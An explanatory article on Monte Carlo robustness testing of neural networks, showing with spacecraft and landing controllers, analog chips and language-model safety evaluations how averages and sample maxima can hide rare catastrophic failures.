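# Rare catastrophic failures and average performance in Monte Carlo robustness tests of neural networks

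## What a Monte Carlo robustness test measures

A Monte Carlo robustness test measures how well a neural network performs when conditions vary. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on weights, which are numbers fitted to data during training. Nobody can work out from the weights alone what a sizeable network will do in every situation. Testers therefore run it many times under randomly drawn conditions and summarise the outcomes in a few numbers, such as an average or the share of runs that failed. The name comes from the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by random sampling. Engineers apply such tests to controllers that land spacecraft and to chips that compute with light or electrical conductance, and safety researchers apply them to chatbots.

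A network can fail rarely but disastrously. Such failures may barely change its average performance across the runs, and if none occurs during the test, no summary of the runs will reflect them. How much a summary reveals about these failures depends on choices the testers made before the first run.

### The steps of a test

In *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks*, Holt, Origer and Izzo (2025) of the European Space Agency tested neural networks that steer low-thrust spacecraft. One of their tests, a descent towards the asteroid Psyche, shows every step of a Monte Carlo robustness test. They first chose a test distribution, the probability distribution from which each run's conditions are drawn. It included errors in the spacecraft's starting position, velocity and mass, with the error in each velocity component equally likely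 to take any value between −8.5 and 8.5 m/s. They then drew 200 sets of conditions and simulated one descent for each. A trial is one run under one draw, so the number of trials, N, was 200.

Each trial yielded two scores, the craft's final distance from its target and its final velocity error. A descent counted as a success if it ended within 2 km and 25 m/s of the target, and as a failure otherwise. The results were then summarized by counting successes. A network that had learned by copying precomputed optimal trajectories succeeded in 22% of the trials.

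Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, gave these steps a general form. Their method needs a network, a distribution over its inputs, and a function s that turns each input into an outcome score, arranged so that a score of zero or more means failure. The failure probability is then

p = P(s(X) ≥ 0),

the chance that an input X from the test distribution fails. Plain Monte Carlo samples from that distribution itself, with no steering towards failures, and estimates p by k/N, where k is the number of failures among the N trials. In one of their examples the network advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn away from a second aircraft, and a score of zero or more marks a violation that could end in a collision. For an image classifier, s is the margin by which the strongest rival label beats the original one, so the predicted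 label changes at zero. The definition has lasted: *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) adopts it and gives the name "probabilistic robustness" to the complement, 1 − p.

Every step involves a judgement, and choosing the distribution is probably the hardest. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argued for drawing inputs as they would occur in the real world, because a failure on a wildly improbable input may be acceptable where nobody is trying to cause one. They conceded that the real distribution is usually unknown and proposed using a standard distribution instead. This is reasonable, but the resulting p is specific to the standard distribution and applies to real use only as far as that distribution resembles the real one.

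Recording a score can also be difficult when a trial produces nothing to measure. In the ten drone-landing trials of *Expert Switching for Robust AAV Landing* (2025), one of the models compared missed the helipad in all four trials at 110 m, and another missed it occasionally. These trials had no touchdown point, so the evaluators recorded them as large-error failures. If they had dropped these trials, the average error would have covered only flights in which the model detected the helipad.

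The failure threshold determines what the final percentage measures. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, call a landing safe only if it meets all of their limits on touchdown position, vertical and horizontal speed, pitch angle, and the contact of both legs with the ground, so a vehicle that lands on target but too fast has failed. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, counts as a failure any chatbot answer, including gibberish, that an automated judge does not label safe and coherent. His failure rates therefore combine harmful answers with useless ones, and readers who want the rate of harmful answers alone have to look at the separate labels.

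The statistics behind k/N usually assume that trials are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chances of the next. Jiang and Yang make their simulated landings independent by drawing fresh starting conditions, disturbances and random seeds for each one. Independence is less certain for a chatbot behind a commercial service. Broadwater warns that repeated answers may be correlated through shared state or the way the service handles requests. If they are, a calculation that assumes independence will make the estimate look more precise than it is.

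### Four things a test can randomise

The most familiar tests vary the inputs or the starting state. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. The testers ran it 100 times in each of four cloud conditions, starting up to 5 m to either side of the centreline and up to 20° off its heading. After 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.287 m from the centreline, and 1.015 m at most. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) add random noise to the input values of ordinary data sets and summarise the effect as the mean squared error of the network's outputs.

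Other tests vary the weights or the hardware instead of the inputs. Analog chips hold a network's weights as physical quantities, such as the conductance of a memory cell, and manufacturing never hits the intended values exactly. *CorrectNet* (2022) simulates this by drawing random errors for the weights of image classifiers, and reports the mean and standard deviation of their accuracy. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (Roy, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) treats an entire simulated optical processor as one trial, with 32 alignment and component settings drawn at random from within their tolerances. Each device's score is its mean error over a set of test inputs, so a device that fails badly on one input in a thousand could still score very well.

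With language models, the randomness can come from the model itself, which usually picks each next word partly by chance. One prompt can therefore yield many different answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that most safety evaluations examine only the distribution of inputs that elicit harm, not the distribution of answers to any one input. They gave 313 harmful requests to Olmo-3-7B, a small open model. When it always chose the most probable next word, it answered one request harmfully (0.3%). When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 17.9% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Because the second figure counts a request even if only one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, comparing the two percentages doesn't show how often a single random answer is harmful.

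Lastly, a test can vary the training seed, the number that fixes the random initial weights and the order in which the network sees its training data. Each trial is then a whole training run, and the test measures the training recipe, of which any one network is a single sample. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled fifty runs of small language models, ten seeds at each of five sizes. Two runs, both at the largest size, were outliers in accuracy, and both had sudden spikes in training error. Because training is expensive, most such tests are far smaller. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeats the fine-tuning of a 35-billion-parameter model on three seeds. The rate at which the model omitted the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41% across the seeds, although all three versions always reasoned in Greek, as intended. Recording only the language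 of the reasoning would have made the recipe look perfectly stable.

A result covers only what the testers randomised. Holt and colleagues put the same network through several tests with the same target and success criterion. The network, which was trained to copy trajectories, reached Psyche in 22% of trials under errors in the starting state, 82% under navigation errors and none under errors in thrust. A second network, trained by trial and error, scored 100% on all three. No single figure describes the first network's robustness, and a report that contained only the navigation test would have been accurate but badly misleading. The taxiing test has the same limit. It used random starting positions under varied clouds, but real taxiways also have skid marks, reflective puddles and spots of paint, as the validation paper notes, and more runs of the same kind would not have reproduced them.

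### The usual summaries

The mean is the sum of the outcome scores divided by the number of trials. It estimates the average outcome over the test distribution. Because every trial has equal weight, a very bad outcome affects the mean in proportion to how bad it is and how often it occurs.

The sample maximum is the worst outcome score among the trials the testers ran. It is easy to confuse with the true worst case, which is the worst outcome over all permitted conditions, however improbable. For example, *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022) uses "worst-case failure" for a sample maximum, the largest final error over 100 random starting points. The true worst case is at least as large as the sample maximum and may be much larger, so some researchers deliberately search for bad conditions.

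The observed failure rate, k/N, is an estimate of the unknown failure probability p, but the rate alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Jiang and Yang compare a controller that lands safely in 10 out of 10 trials with one that lands safely in 200 out of 200. Both have an observed failure rate of zero, but the evidence for the second is much stronger.

An upper confidence bound quantifies that difference. It is a ceiling on p, computed from k and N by a fixed rule. The rule is trustworthy because, if the testers repeated the entire test many times, the ceiling would fall below the true p in at most a stated fraction d of the repetitions. With d = 0.05 it is a 95% bound. The 95% describes the rule, since any particular ceiling is either above p or below it. Roy and colleagues found a device with an unusually large error by deliberate search, and none of 1,000 random devices matched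 it. They concluded that the chance of drawing so bad a device is at most 0.37%. (They used the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, so d is 0.025 for that end alone.) They stress that the bound limits how often such errors occur but not how large they can be.

### Controllers A and B

Two imaginary landing controllers with known outcome distributions illustrate how these summaries differ. The outcome score is the distance in metres between the touchdown point and the target. Controller A lands 1 m from the target in 99.9% of trials and 500 m from it in the remaining 0.1%. Controller B lands 1.6 m from the target every time. For any failure threshold between 1.6 m and 500 m, the failure probability is 0.001 for A and zero for B.

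Real tests look much like this. *Adaptive Generalized ZEM-ZEV Feedback Guidance for Planetary Landing* (2020) reports 1,000 trials of a neural planetary lander trained on starting points up to 500 m to either side of the nominal one. The lander reached the target accurately, never violated its constraint and touched down at less than 5 cm/s. But nobody knows the true distribution of outcomes for a real lander, and the 1,000 trials are the only evidence about it.

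### Heavy tails and rare second modes

A score has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a level x falls more slowly, as x grows, than any exponential curve. People often use the term more loosely for any distribution with occasional disasters. The standard example of a heavy tail is a power law, in which the probability is roughly proportional to x^(−a) for large x. The number a is called the tail index, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. If a = 2, doubling the level divides the probability of exceeding it by about four, however large x becomes.

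Controller A's error distribution is narrow except for a rare second mode, a small separate group of very bad outcomes. It has no heavy tail, since its error never exceeds 500 m. The difference matters in practice because, with a heavy tail, testers tend to get some warning of enormous errors. Moderately large errors occur more often, and a tester who sees them has reason to suspect that larger ones are possible. Controller A never misses by 5 m or 50 m, so its results look perfectly consistent until the first 500 m miss.

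It can be hard to tell from data whether bad runs form a separate group or belong to the long tail of a single distribution. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight training runs of one language model that differ only in their seed, scored by perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Five runs finished between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three finished at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Those three are clearly worse than the rest, and three bad runs in eight is not rare, but eight values are too few to show whether they form a separate group.

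Accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier gets right, lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, but it can still fall close to zero. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes chips that store weights in analog memory and check each weight as they write it, so that every individual error stays small. A search for the most damaging combination of these small errors raised the error rate of representative networks to close to 100%. Because the search looked only for the worst case, it does not estimate how often a manufactured chip would fail this badly. The lower limit on accuracy does not limit how many chips could do so.

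## How a good average can coexist with catastrophic failures

Controller A lands 500 m from its target in one landing out of a thousand, yet its mean error is lower than that of controller B, which always lands 1.6 m away. A's true mean is

0.999 × 1 m + 0.001 × 500 m = 1.499 m.

The 500 m misses add 0.5 m to A's mean, a third of the total. They occur only once in a thousand landings, so they add less than the extra 0.6 m that B misses by on every landing. A tester who knew only the two true means would rank A first.

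### What a test of controller A would report

In practice, testers have to estimate the mean from a sample. The chance that N independent trials contain no failure is (1 − p)^N. For A, this chance is 37% in a test of 1,000 trials and 82% in a test of 200. In every test without a failure, all the landings are 1 m off, so the sample mean is 1 m.

Testers usually report a mean with its standard error, which estimates how far the sample mean typically lies from the true mean. They compute it by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √N. When every score is 1 m, the standard deviation is zero, so the reported standard error is also zero. The true standard error is about 0.5 m, because A's error distribution has a standard deviation of 499 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 15.8 m, which is then divided by √1000.

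A test of 1,000 trials can turn out in these ways:

| Failures in 1,000 trials | Chance | Sample mean | Reported standard error | Does A rank above B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1.00 m | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 37% | 1.50 m | 0.50 m | yes |
| 2 | 18% | 2.00 m | 0.71 m | no |
| 3 or more | 8% | 2.50 m or more | 0.86 m or more | no |

The interval within 1.96 standard errors of the sample mean should contain the true mean in 95% of repeated tests, but for A it does so in only 63%. Almost all the misses come from tests without a failure, where the interval is the single point 1 m, so a miss nearly always makes A look better than it is.

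With 200 trials, the sample mean cannot be close to the true mean of 1.499 m, because it is 1 m if no failure occurs and at least 3.5 m if one does. The sample mean is unbiased, meaning that it averages 1.499 m over many repeated tests, but testers normally run only one test. Distinguishing A's mean from B's, which is only 0.1 m higher, would take roughly 100,000 trials.

The median, the middle score when all the scores are ranked, hides the failure more thoroughly. A's true median is 1 m, and it would still be 1 m if the bad landings were 500 km off or made up 40% of all landings. Running more trials would not change that. A median is therefore safe only alongside a summary that responds to extremes. For example, *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* reports each controller's median extra cost over 100 simulated runs alongside the largest final error in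 the same runs.

Squaring the errors before averaging has the opposite effect. A's mean squared error is 251 m² and B's is 2.56 m², so the ranking reverses. Squaring helps only if the test contains a failure, and it helps less when each score is already an average. Levene and Harris define robustness as the level that a network's mean squared error stays below in 95% of random noise draws, but they average over all the test inputs first. In one of their tests, which used 1,000 images of handwritten digits, a completely wrong prediction scored 1 and the mean score without noise was 0.0137. If noise changed one prediction from perfectly right to completely wrong, the mean would rise by 0.001. About 14 predictions would have to fail this way to double the mean, which is one of the warning thresholds Levene and Harris suggest.

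### Tails with infinite variance

Controller A's variance, the square of its standard deviation, is large but finite. Errors with a power-law tail can have infinite variance. Suppose the chance of an error above x is (m/x)^a for every x above some minimum m, where a is the tail index. Errors between 2x and 4x are 2^(−a) times as likely as errors between x and 2x, and twice as large, so they contribute 2^(1−a) times as much to the mean. If a is greater than 1, the contributions shrink with each doubling of x and add up to a finite mean. Otherwise, the mean is infinite. The variance depends on the squares of the errors, which quadruple with each doubling, so the factor becomes 2^(2−a) and the variance is infinite when a is 2 or less.

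A hypothetical controller C has a minimum error of 0.5 m and a tail index of 1.5. Its true mean error is 1.5 m, almost the same as A's, but its variance is infinite. Its error exceeds 50 m with probability 0.001, so a test of 1,000 trials again has a 37% chance of containing no such error. Errors above 50 m account for a tenth of the true mean, so a test that contains none of them will usually underestimate it.

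Error bars rely on the central limit theorem. Under the usual form of the theorem, the mean of many independent scores with finite variance is approximately normally distributed around the true mean, with a spread proportional to 1/√N. If a lies between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite. The sample mean still converges to the true mean, but its typical error shrinks only in proportion to 1/N^(1−1/a). For controller C the exponent is one third, so cutting the typical error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many trials instead of the usual 100 times. The distribution of the sample mean also keeps a power-law tail however large N becomes, so "plus or minus two standard errors" loses its usual meaning. If a is 1 or less, there is no finite mean to converge to, and the sample mean tends to grow as trials accumulate.

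Software will print an error bar anyway, because any finite list of scores has a finite standard deviation. For controller C, that standard deviation tends to grow by about half with every tenfold increase in N. A standard deviation that keeps growing as testers add trials is a sign of a heavy tail. The problem is milder when the tail index is somewhat above 2. The theorem then applies, but the sample standard deviation is a poor estimate until N is very large, because it too depends on rare extremes.

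Convergence plots, which show the running mean after each trial, are a common way to decide when to stop testing. The n-th trial changes the running mean by the difference between its score and the previous mean, divided by n. The line therefore flattens as n grows for almost any data, because each new trial carries less weight. Controller A's line stays at exactly 1 m until the first failure, and there is a 61% chance that it stays there for the first 500 trials. If the first failure comes at trial 700, the line jumps to 1.71 m, then starts to flatten again. A settled line shows that recent trials resembled earlier ones, but it gives no information about outcomes that haven't occurred yet.

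All physical scores are bounded, and simulations often impose a tighter limit. For example, the aircraft simulations in *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* stop once the altitude is more than 300 m from its target. A limit makes the variance finite, but a test may still greatly underestimate it. If testers recorded every error of controller C above 10 km as 10 km, its true standard deviation would be about 12 m. In a test of 1,000 trials with no error above 50 m, testers would typically measure about 2 m. When the limit is far beyond any error in the test, the infinite-variance theory is probably a better guide than the usual formula.

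### When the mean is the right summary

The mean is the right summary when losses add up over many uses. Suppose a rover has to drive from each touchdown point to the target, and every metre costs the same. Over a million landings, A's rovers would drive about 1,499 km and B's 1,600 km. The random variation in A's total is only about 16 km, so A is reliably cheaper, and its 500 m misses would not be a good reason to reject it if only the total driving cost mattered.

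This holds only if distance is the real loss. If a 500 m miss destroys the lander, a million landings would destroy about a thousand landers with A and none with B. Much of the criticism of averages is really about the choice of score, and the mean can reflect this difference if testers choose a different one. If they score each trial 1 when the lander is lost and 0 otherwise, the mean equals the failure probability, which is 0.001 for A and zero for B.

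The argument also assumes enough uses after testing for good and bad outcomes to average out. An operator who plans a single landing will miss by either 1 m or 500 m, never by the mean of 1.499 m. The probability of a 500 m miss matters more to that operator than the mean.

Finally, the test must include enough trials to sample the tail. When failures are rare, the relative uncertainty in their contribution to the mean is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of failures observed. For 10% precision, testers need about 100 failures, which for controller A again means about 100,000 trials. With only one or two failures, the mean is a very unreliable measure of the tail's contribution.

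### How feedback turns small errors into large failures

Feedback is a common cause of catastrophic failures in neural controllers. A controller takes the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed, as input and outputs a command. The command changes the state, which becomes the next input, so an error in one command affects every later one.

Suppose each command adds an error of 1 mm to the vehicle's position, and the system multiplies the existing deviation by a factor g between commands. If g is 0.9, feedback shrinks earlier errors and the deviation never exceeds 1 cm. If g is 1.1, the deviation reaches about 138 m after 100 commands, even though the network's error per command is the same.

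Usually g is below 1, since feedback is meant to correct deviations. Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo (2016), in *Real-time optimal control via Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to land simulated quadcopters and spacecraft by copying precomputed optimal commands. They report that the landings were close to optimal and that the networks also worked from some states outside the training region. Their simulations assumed perfect knowledge of the vehicle's state, so they did not test whether the networks tolerate measurement errors.

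Whether deviations grow or shrink depends partly on the slope of the network's output, meaning how strongly the command changes when the state changes a little. For small deviations x from a resting point, the standard approximation is

dx/dt ≈ (F + G·S) x,

where F describes how the vehicle behaves without corrections, G describes the effect of a command, and S is the network's slope. Small deviations die out if every eigenvalue of F + G·S, a number that gives the growth rate of one pattern of deviation, has a negative real part. The usual test error compares the network's commands with the optimal commands and ignores the slope. The two can differ sharply. A ripple of height 0.01 that repeats every 0.02 units changes the command by at most 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to about 3, which can be enough to make a stable resting point unstable.

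The ripple alone would often do little harm, because a push of at most 0.01 may move the vehicle only slightly before the rest of the controller stops it. The greater danger is that the vehicle drifts into states missing from the training data, where the network's errors are likely to be larger and so push it further away.

### Accurate networks that could not hold a steady state

Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2022) tested this directly in *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability*. They solved many control problems from random starting states and fitted networks to the optimal commands. They measured test error as the mean size of the command error divided by the largest optimal command in the test set. This captures what matters only indirectly, because it averages over all the test points and is computed without the network controlling anything.

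Their first problem was an unstable fluid-like system with 64 state variables and two controls. For each amount of training data they trained every type of network ten times, with new random trajectories and new initial weights. They measured the test error on 500 separate trajectories. Then they let each network control the system from 100 random starting states at the edge of the training domain, where they expected the networks to be less accurate and the system harder to control, and recorded the largest final error. (A clean result over 100 starts still leaves room for rarer failures.)

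Standard networks needed a very low test error before they were stable even close to the target, and only the most accurate of them brought the system to rest there. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues also designed networks around a classical linear controller, which is reliable near the target. These designs subtract the network's own output and slope at the target, so the combined controller matches the classical one exactly at that point. They stabilised the system from all 100 starts in every training run. Their test errors were similar to those of the standard networks, so test error could not have been used to predict which group would fail. The success of a design that sets the slope at the target also supports the explanation in terms of slopes, although the researchers still list the cause of these failures as an open question.

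They then trained networks to control a simulated fixed-wing unmanned aircraft with 13 state variables and four controls, using training sets of 32, 64, 128 or 256 trajectories and again ten training runs for each size. The aircraft could start up to 150 m above or below its target altitude, in almost any orientation and already rotating. Most of the standard networks, including some with low test errors, failed to stabilise it in at least one of 100 test flights. In one flight the aircraft followed the optimal path closely, then suddenly became unstable and settled into the wrong steady state. The special designs did clearly better but also had trouble from some starts. Each network's score is its largest final error, which indicates whether it failed in any flight but not in how many.

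Unlike controller A's failures, these were not rare, so a modest number of simulated flights would expose most of the bad networks. Their average was good because it measured individual commands, although the question was about whole flights. A larger test set would have made that average more precise but no more relevant to whole flights.

The choice of starting states can have a similar effect. In *Fuel-optimal powered descent guidance for lunar pinpoint landing using neural networks*, Wang, Chen and Li (2024) trained two networks to steer a simulated lunar lander, with mean squared errors of about 6 × 10⁻⁶ on outputs scaled from 0 to 1. When they drew starting states at random from a set range, few landings succeeded. They then drew 100 starting states from the data set built for the networks, 70% of which had been used for training, and all 100 landings succeeded, with final speed errors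 below 2 m/s against a limit of 5 m/s.

Wang and colleagues suspect that many of the first starts had no solution, because small deviations may have required changes in thrust too fast for any engine. That may be right, but it would be hard to check with the conventional solver they used for comparison, which found solutions for only 44 of the 100 good starts, although all 100 have one by construction. Wasted fuel is also known only for those 44 cases. The networks wasted less than 0.25 kg in 40 of them, and the largest waste was just under 4.5 kg. The waste in the other 56 cases is unknown and could be larger.

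### Spacecraft networks under small disturbances

Holt and colleagues show that a network can perform well in an undisturbed flight but fail when small thrust errors are introduced. On the planned descent to Psyche, with no errors, the optimal solution burned about 13.9 kg of fuel. The network trained to copy optimal trajectories burned only 0.74 kg more, while the one trained by trial and error burned 5.03 kg more. But in the thrust test, where errors were no larger than 5%, the copying network never reached Psyche, while the other network always succeeded.

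The copying network had learned from 350,000 trajectories, so a shortage of data is an unlikely explanation. Holt and colleagues' explanation is that copying shows a network little besides optimal trajectories, whereas trial and error exposes it to random starts and random actions, and so to the states that follow a mistake. The results for a landing on the comet 67P fit this explanation. Navigation errors of up to 5 m and 0.1 m/s in each component, renewed every five minutes, carried the copying network far outside its training trajectories, and it never reached the target. The network trained by trial and error reached it in 74.5% of trials.

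Counting successes avoids the main weakness of an average miss distance, but the success rate still depends on what counts as success. In a Psyche test with random engine outages, the copying network succeeded in 100% of trials if it only had to come within 2 km of the target, but in only 64.5% if it also had to meet the speed limit.

A success rate also doesn't measure how close the successful trials came to failing, so Holt and colleagues plot bundles of trajectories. On an interplanetary transfer of about four and a half years, both networks succeeded in all 200 trials with errors in the starting state, but the plots show a tighter bundle for the network trained by trial and error, which suggests more margin. Results under other disturbances only partly supported this. That network succeeded more often than the other under thrust errors (98.5% vs. 84.5%) but less often under engine outages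 (93% vs. 98.5%).

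## How to read the largest error over many random trials

Since an average can hide a rare disaster, many testers also report the sample maximum, which is the largest error in the test. Any disaster that occurs during the test will show up in it. The maximum also supports a precise guarantee about how common worse outcomes are, but not about how bad they can be.

### The guarantee

Rank all possible outcomes under the test distribution from best to worst, and mark off the worst fraction e, for example the worst 5%. One trial misses this fraction with probability 1 − e, so N independent trials all miss it with probability

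(1 − e)^N.

If at least one trial lands in the worst fraction, the sample maximum lies there too, and at most a fraction e of outcomes can exceed it. Testers who want this to hold with confidence 1 − d therefore need (1 − e)^N to be no larger than d. Taking logarithms gives

N ≥ ln(1/d) / ln(1/(1 − e)).

For 95% coverage at 95% confidence, e and d are both 0.05. The right-hand side is then 58.4, so 59 trials are enough. Raising the confidence to 99% at the same coverage increases the number to only 90. Raising coverage requires many more trials, because N grows roughly as 3/e at 95% confidence. At that confidence, 99% coverage takes 299 trials and 99.9% coverage takes 2,995.

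Testers can also solve the formula for e once a test is complete, which gives e = 1 − d^(1/N). For 100 trials at 95% confidence, e is 2.95%. *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* scores each network by its largest final error over 100 random starts, so up to 2.95% of starts could end with a larger error, by an unknown amount. The average share is smaller. If ties are impossible, a 101st trial is as likely as any of the others to be the worst of the 101, so on average just under 1% of outcomes exceed the maximum over 100 trials.

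### Factories, reactors and control systems

The guarantee began in manufacturing, where Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories wanted ways to make guarantees about mass-produced lots of parts, according to Mosteller's encyclopedia entry *Wilks, S. S.* The statistician Samuel Wilks found that the smallest and largest values in a sample could provide them, and in 1941 he published a paper on the sample sizes required. He used both values because a part can be too small or too large. In Mosteller's example, the smallest and largest of 10 measurements enclose at least 80% of the population with probability 0.62. If only the largest matters, the probability that at least 80% of the population lies below it is 0.89.

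These two cases are easy to confuse. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* concludes from 100 runs of a computer model, at 95% confidence, that at most 4.7% of further runs would exceed the largest result. That is true, but 4.7% is the combined limit for runs above the largest result or below the smallest. The limit for runs above the largest result alone is 2.95%.

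Nuclear engineers adopted the method in the early 1990s, when the German reactor safety institute GRS introduced it, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017). They run a simulation 59 times, drawing the reactor's uncertain parameters at random each time, and use the largest result as an upper limit. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its good fit with existing regulation.

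Control engineers arrived at the same formula while trying to find the worst behaviour of a control system over all permitted values of its uncertain parameters. Many such problems are NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a practical time as the system grows. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, treated the parameters as random and derived explicit sample sizes. Chen and Zhou (2008), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, credit the formula above to them and to Khargonekar and Tikku, who found it independently.

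Tempo and colleagues emphasise that their sample sizes are much smaller than classical ones. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard classical bound, requires about 18,400 trials to estimate a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, compared with 299 here. Much of the reduction comes from the task being easier. The 299 trials provide a level that at most 1% of outcomes exceed, but they do not estimate the probability of exceeding a level the testers choose.

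### Why neither the tail nor the dimension matters

The derivation uses only the ranking of the outcomes, so it needs no assumption about the shape of the tail. It would be the same if every error above the 95th percentile were a thousand times larger. Chen and Zhou proved that the formula remains valid when the scores do not vary continuously and can therefore tie, although it may then require more trials than necessary.

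The formula doesn't include the number of randomised conditions, because each trial reduces all of them to one score. The optical processor that Roy and colleagues simulated has 32 such conditions. Testing every combination of just two values per condition would take about 4.3 billion runs. A random test needs 299 trials for 99% coverage, and would need the same number with 32,000 conditions.

However, the guarantee does not cover the true worst case. If a test of Controller A with 1,000 trials contains none of its 500 m misses, the sample maximum is 1 m. The tester can then state with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of landings miss by more than 1 m. This statement is correct, since the true share is 0.1%, but the tester does not learn that those landings miss by 500 m.

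A better analysis of the same scores would not remove this limit. If any system were changed so that one outcome in a million became an error of 1,000 km, a test of 100 trials would still produce the same results with probability 99.99%, so those results cannot rule out the change. To bound the worst case, testers need outside knowledge, such as a limit on how fast the error can change as the conditions change. They would then need a trial near every permitted combination of conditions, and the number of trials would usually grow exponentially with the number of conditions.

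The guarantee also depends on the test distribution. In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu ask which distribution is reasonable when engineers know only the range of each parameter. They use two worst-case criteria to argue for the uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to equally sized parts of the range. This is a sensible default if nothing more is known about real use.

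### How the maximum grows with N

Each additional trial can raise the sample maximum but never lower it. How fast the maximum grows depends on the tail of the error distribution, as the following table shows for three cases. The normal column gives the average maximum over N trials. The power-law column is for errors with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 1.5. It gives N^(1/1.5), the level that one trial in N exceeds on average, which indicates the size of a typical maximum.

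| Trials | Outcomes that may exceed the maximum (95% confidence) | Normal errors, in standard deviations | Power-law errors | Chance that controller A's maximum is 500 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 2.5 | 22 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3.2 | 100 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3.9 | 460 | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 4.4 | 2,150 | almost 100% |

For normal errors, going from 1,000 to 100,000 trials raises the maximum by little more than a third. For the power law, it multiplies the maximum by more than 20. Controller A's maximum stays at 1 m until the first failure, rises then, and never rises again. The maximum alone does not show which of these patterns applies, and a tester who has run only 1,000 trials often cannot tell from the rest of the data either. Estimating how bad the unseen outcomes are requires an assumption about the tail, which the guarantee does not include.

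Maxima from tests of different sizes are not comparable. Suppose two teams test the same controller, one with 1,000 trials and the other with 100. If ties are impossible, each of the 1,100 trials is equally likely to have the largest error, so the larger test has the larger maximum with probability 1,000/1,100, or about 91%. A reader who compared the two reports would probably conclude that the more thoroughly tested controller was worse.

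### One maximum is a noisy score

The maximum varies widely from test to test, even when N is the same. Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis*, showed this by replacing the reactor simulation with random numbers from a lognormal distribution, which is skewed towards large values. Their first test, of 59 runs, gave a maximum of about 45. When they repeated the test 1,000 times, the maxima ranged from 22 to 132.

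They object that such a method fails the basic requirement that a repeated safety analysis should give roughly the same limit. Before either test is run, the second is as likely to give a larger maximum as a smaller one. This is a good reason not to treat the maximum as a fixed property of the system, but it does not refute the guarantee, which their experiment supported. About 940 of the 1,000 maxima exceeded the true 95th percentile, close to the 952 that the formula predicts.

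They also point out that "95/95" is only one way to describe the test. The largest error in 59 trials is an upper bound for 95% of outcomes with 95% confidence, and for 98% of outcomes with 70% confidence. Neither statement rules out a failure. If 1% of conditions lead to a failure, there is a 55% chance that 59 trials will miss all of them.

Random variation in the largest value can change a safety decision. In *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, Pál and Makai (2005) drew four samples of 100 runs from one lognormal distribution. The largest values were 33.25, 38.28, 35.88 and 53.05. If the maximum had to stay below a safety limit of 40, the first three samples would have passed and the fourth would have failed, although all four came from the same distribution.

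The maximum is also not a good estimate of the percentile it covers. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, compared the two for a standard normal distribution. The 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, but the limit from 59 runs was about 2.31, which is 41% higher. They warn that such limits can be overly conservative. The excess provides the confidence, because a limit that matched the percentile on average would fall below it in a large share of tests. However, the limit is conservative only for the 95th percentile and may be far below the true worst case.

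Ranking two systems by their maxima is most unreliable when the tails are heavy. Suppose controllers D and E both have power-law errors with a tail index of 1.5, and E's errors are twice as large as D's throughout the distribution. If testers run the same large number of trials on each, E has the larger maximum in only about 74% of comparisons. More trials would not raise this percentage, because both maxima grow by the same factor and their relative scatter stays the same.

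### Better ways to report the worst trials

Comparing the largest errors from two tests requires, at a minimum, that both tests have the same number of trials. If one test is larger, testers can randomly divide its trials into batches the size of the smaller test and use the largest error from each batch. This removes the advantage the smaller test gets from having fewer trials, but the largest errors are still noisy.

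Testers can reduce the noise by splitting 1,000 trials into ten batches of 100, reporting the largest error in each batch, and comparing controllers by the median of these ten maxima. This ranks controllers D and E correctly about 95% of the time, with no additional trials. The spread of the ten maxima also indicates how far off a single one could have been. But the median describes less extreme outcomes than the overall maximum, typically a level that about 0.7% of trials exceed, and for controller A it would almost always be 1 m. Testers should therefore also report the overall maximum.

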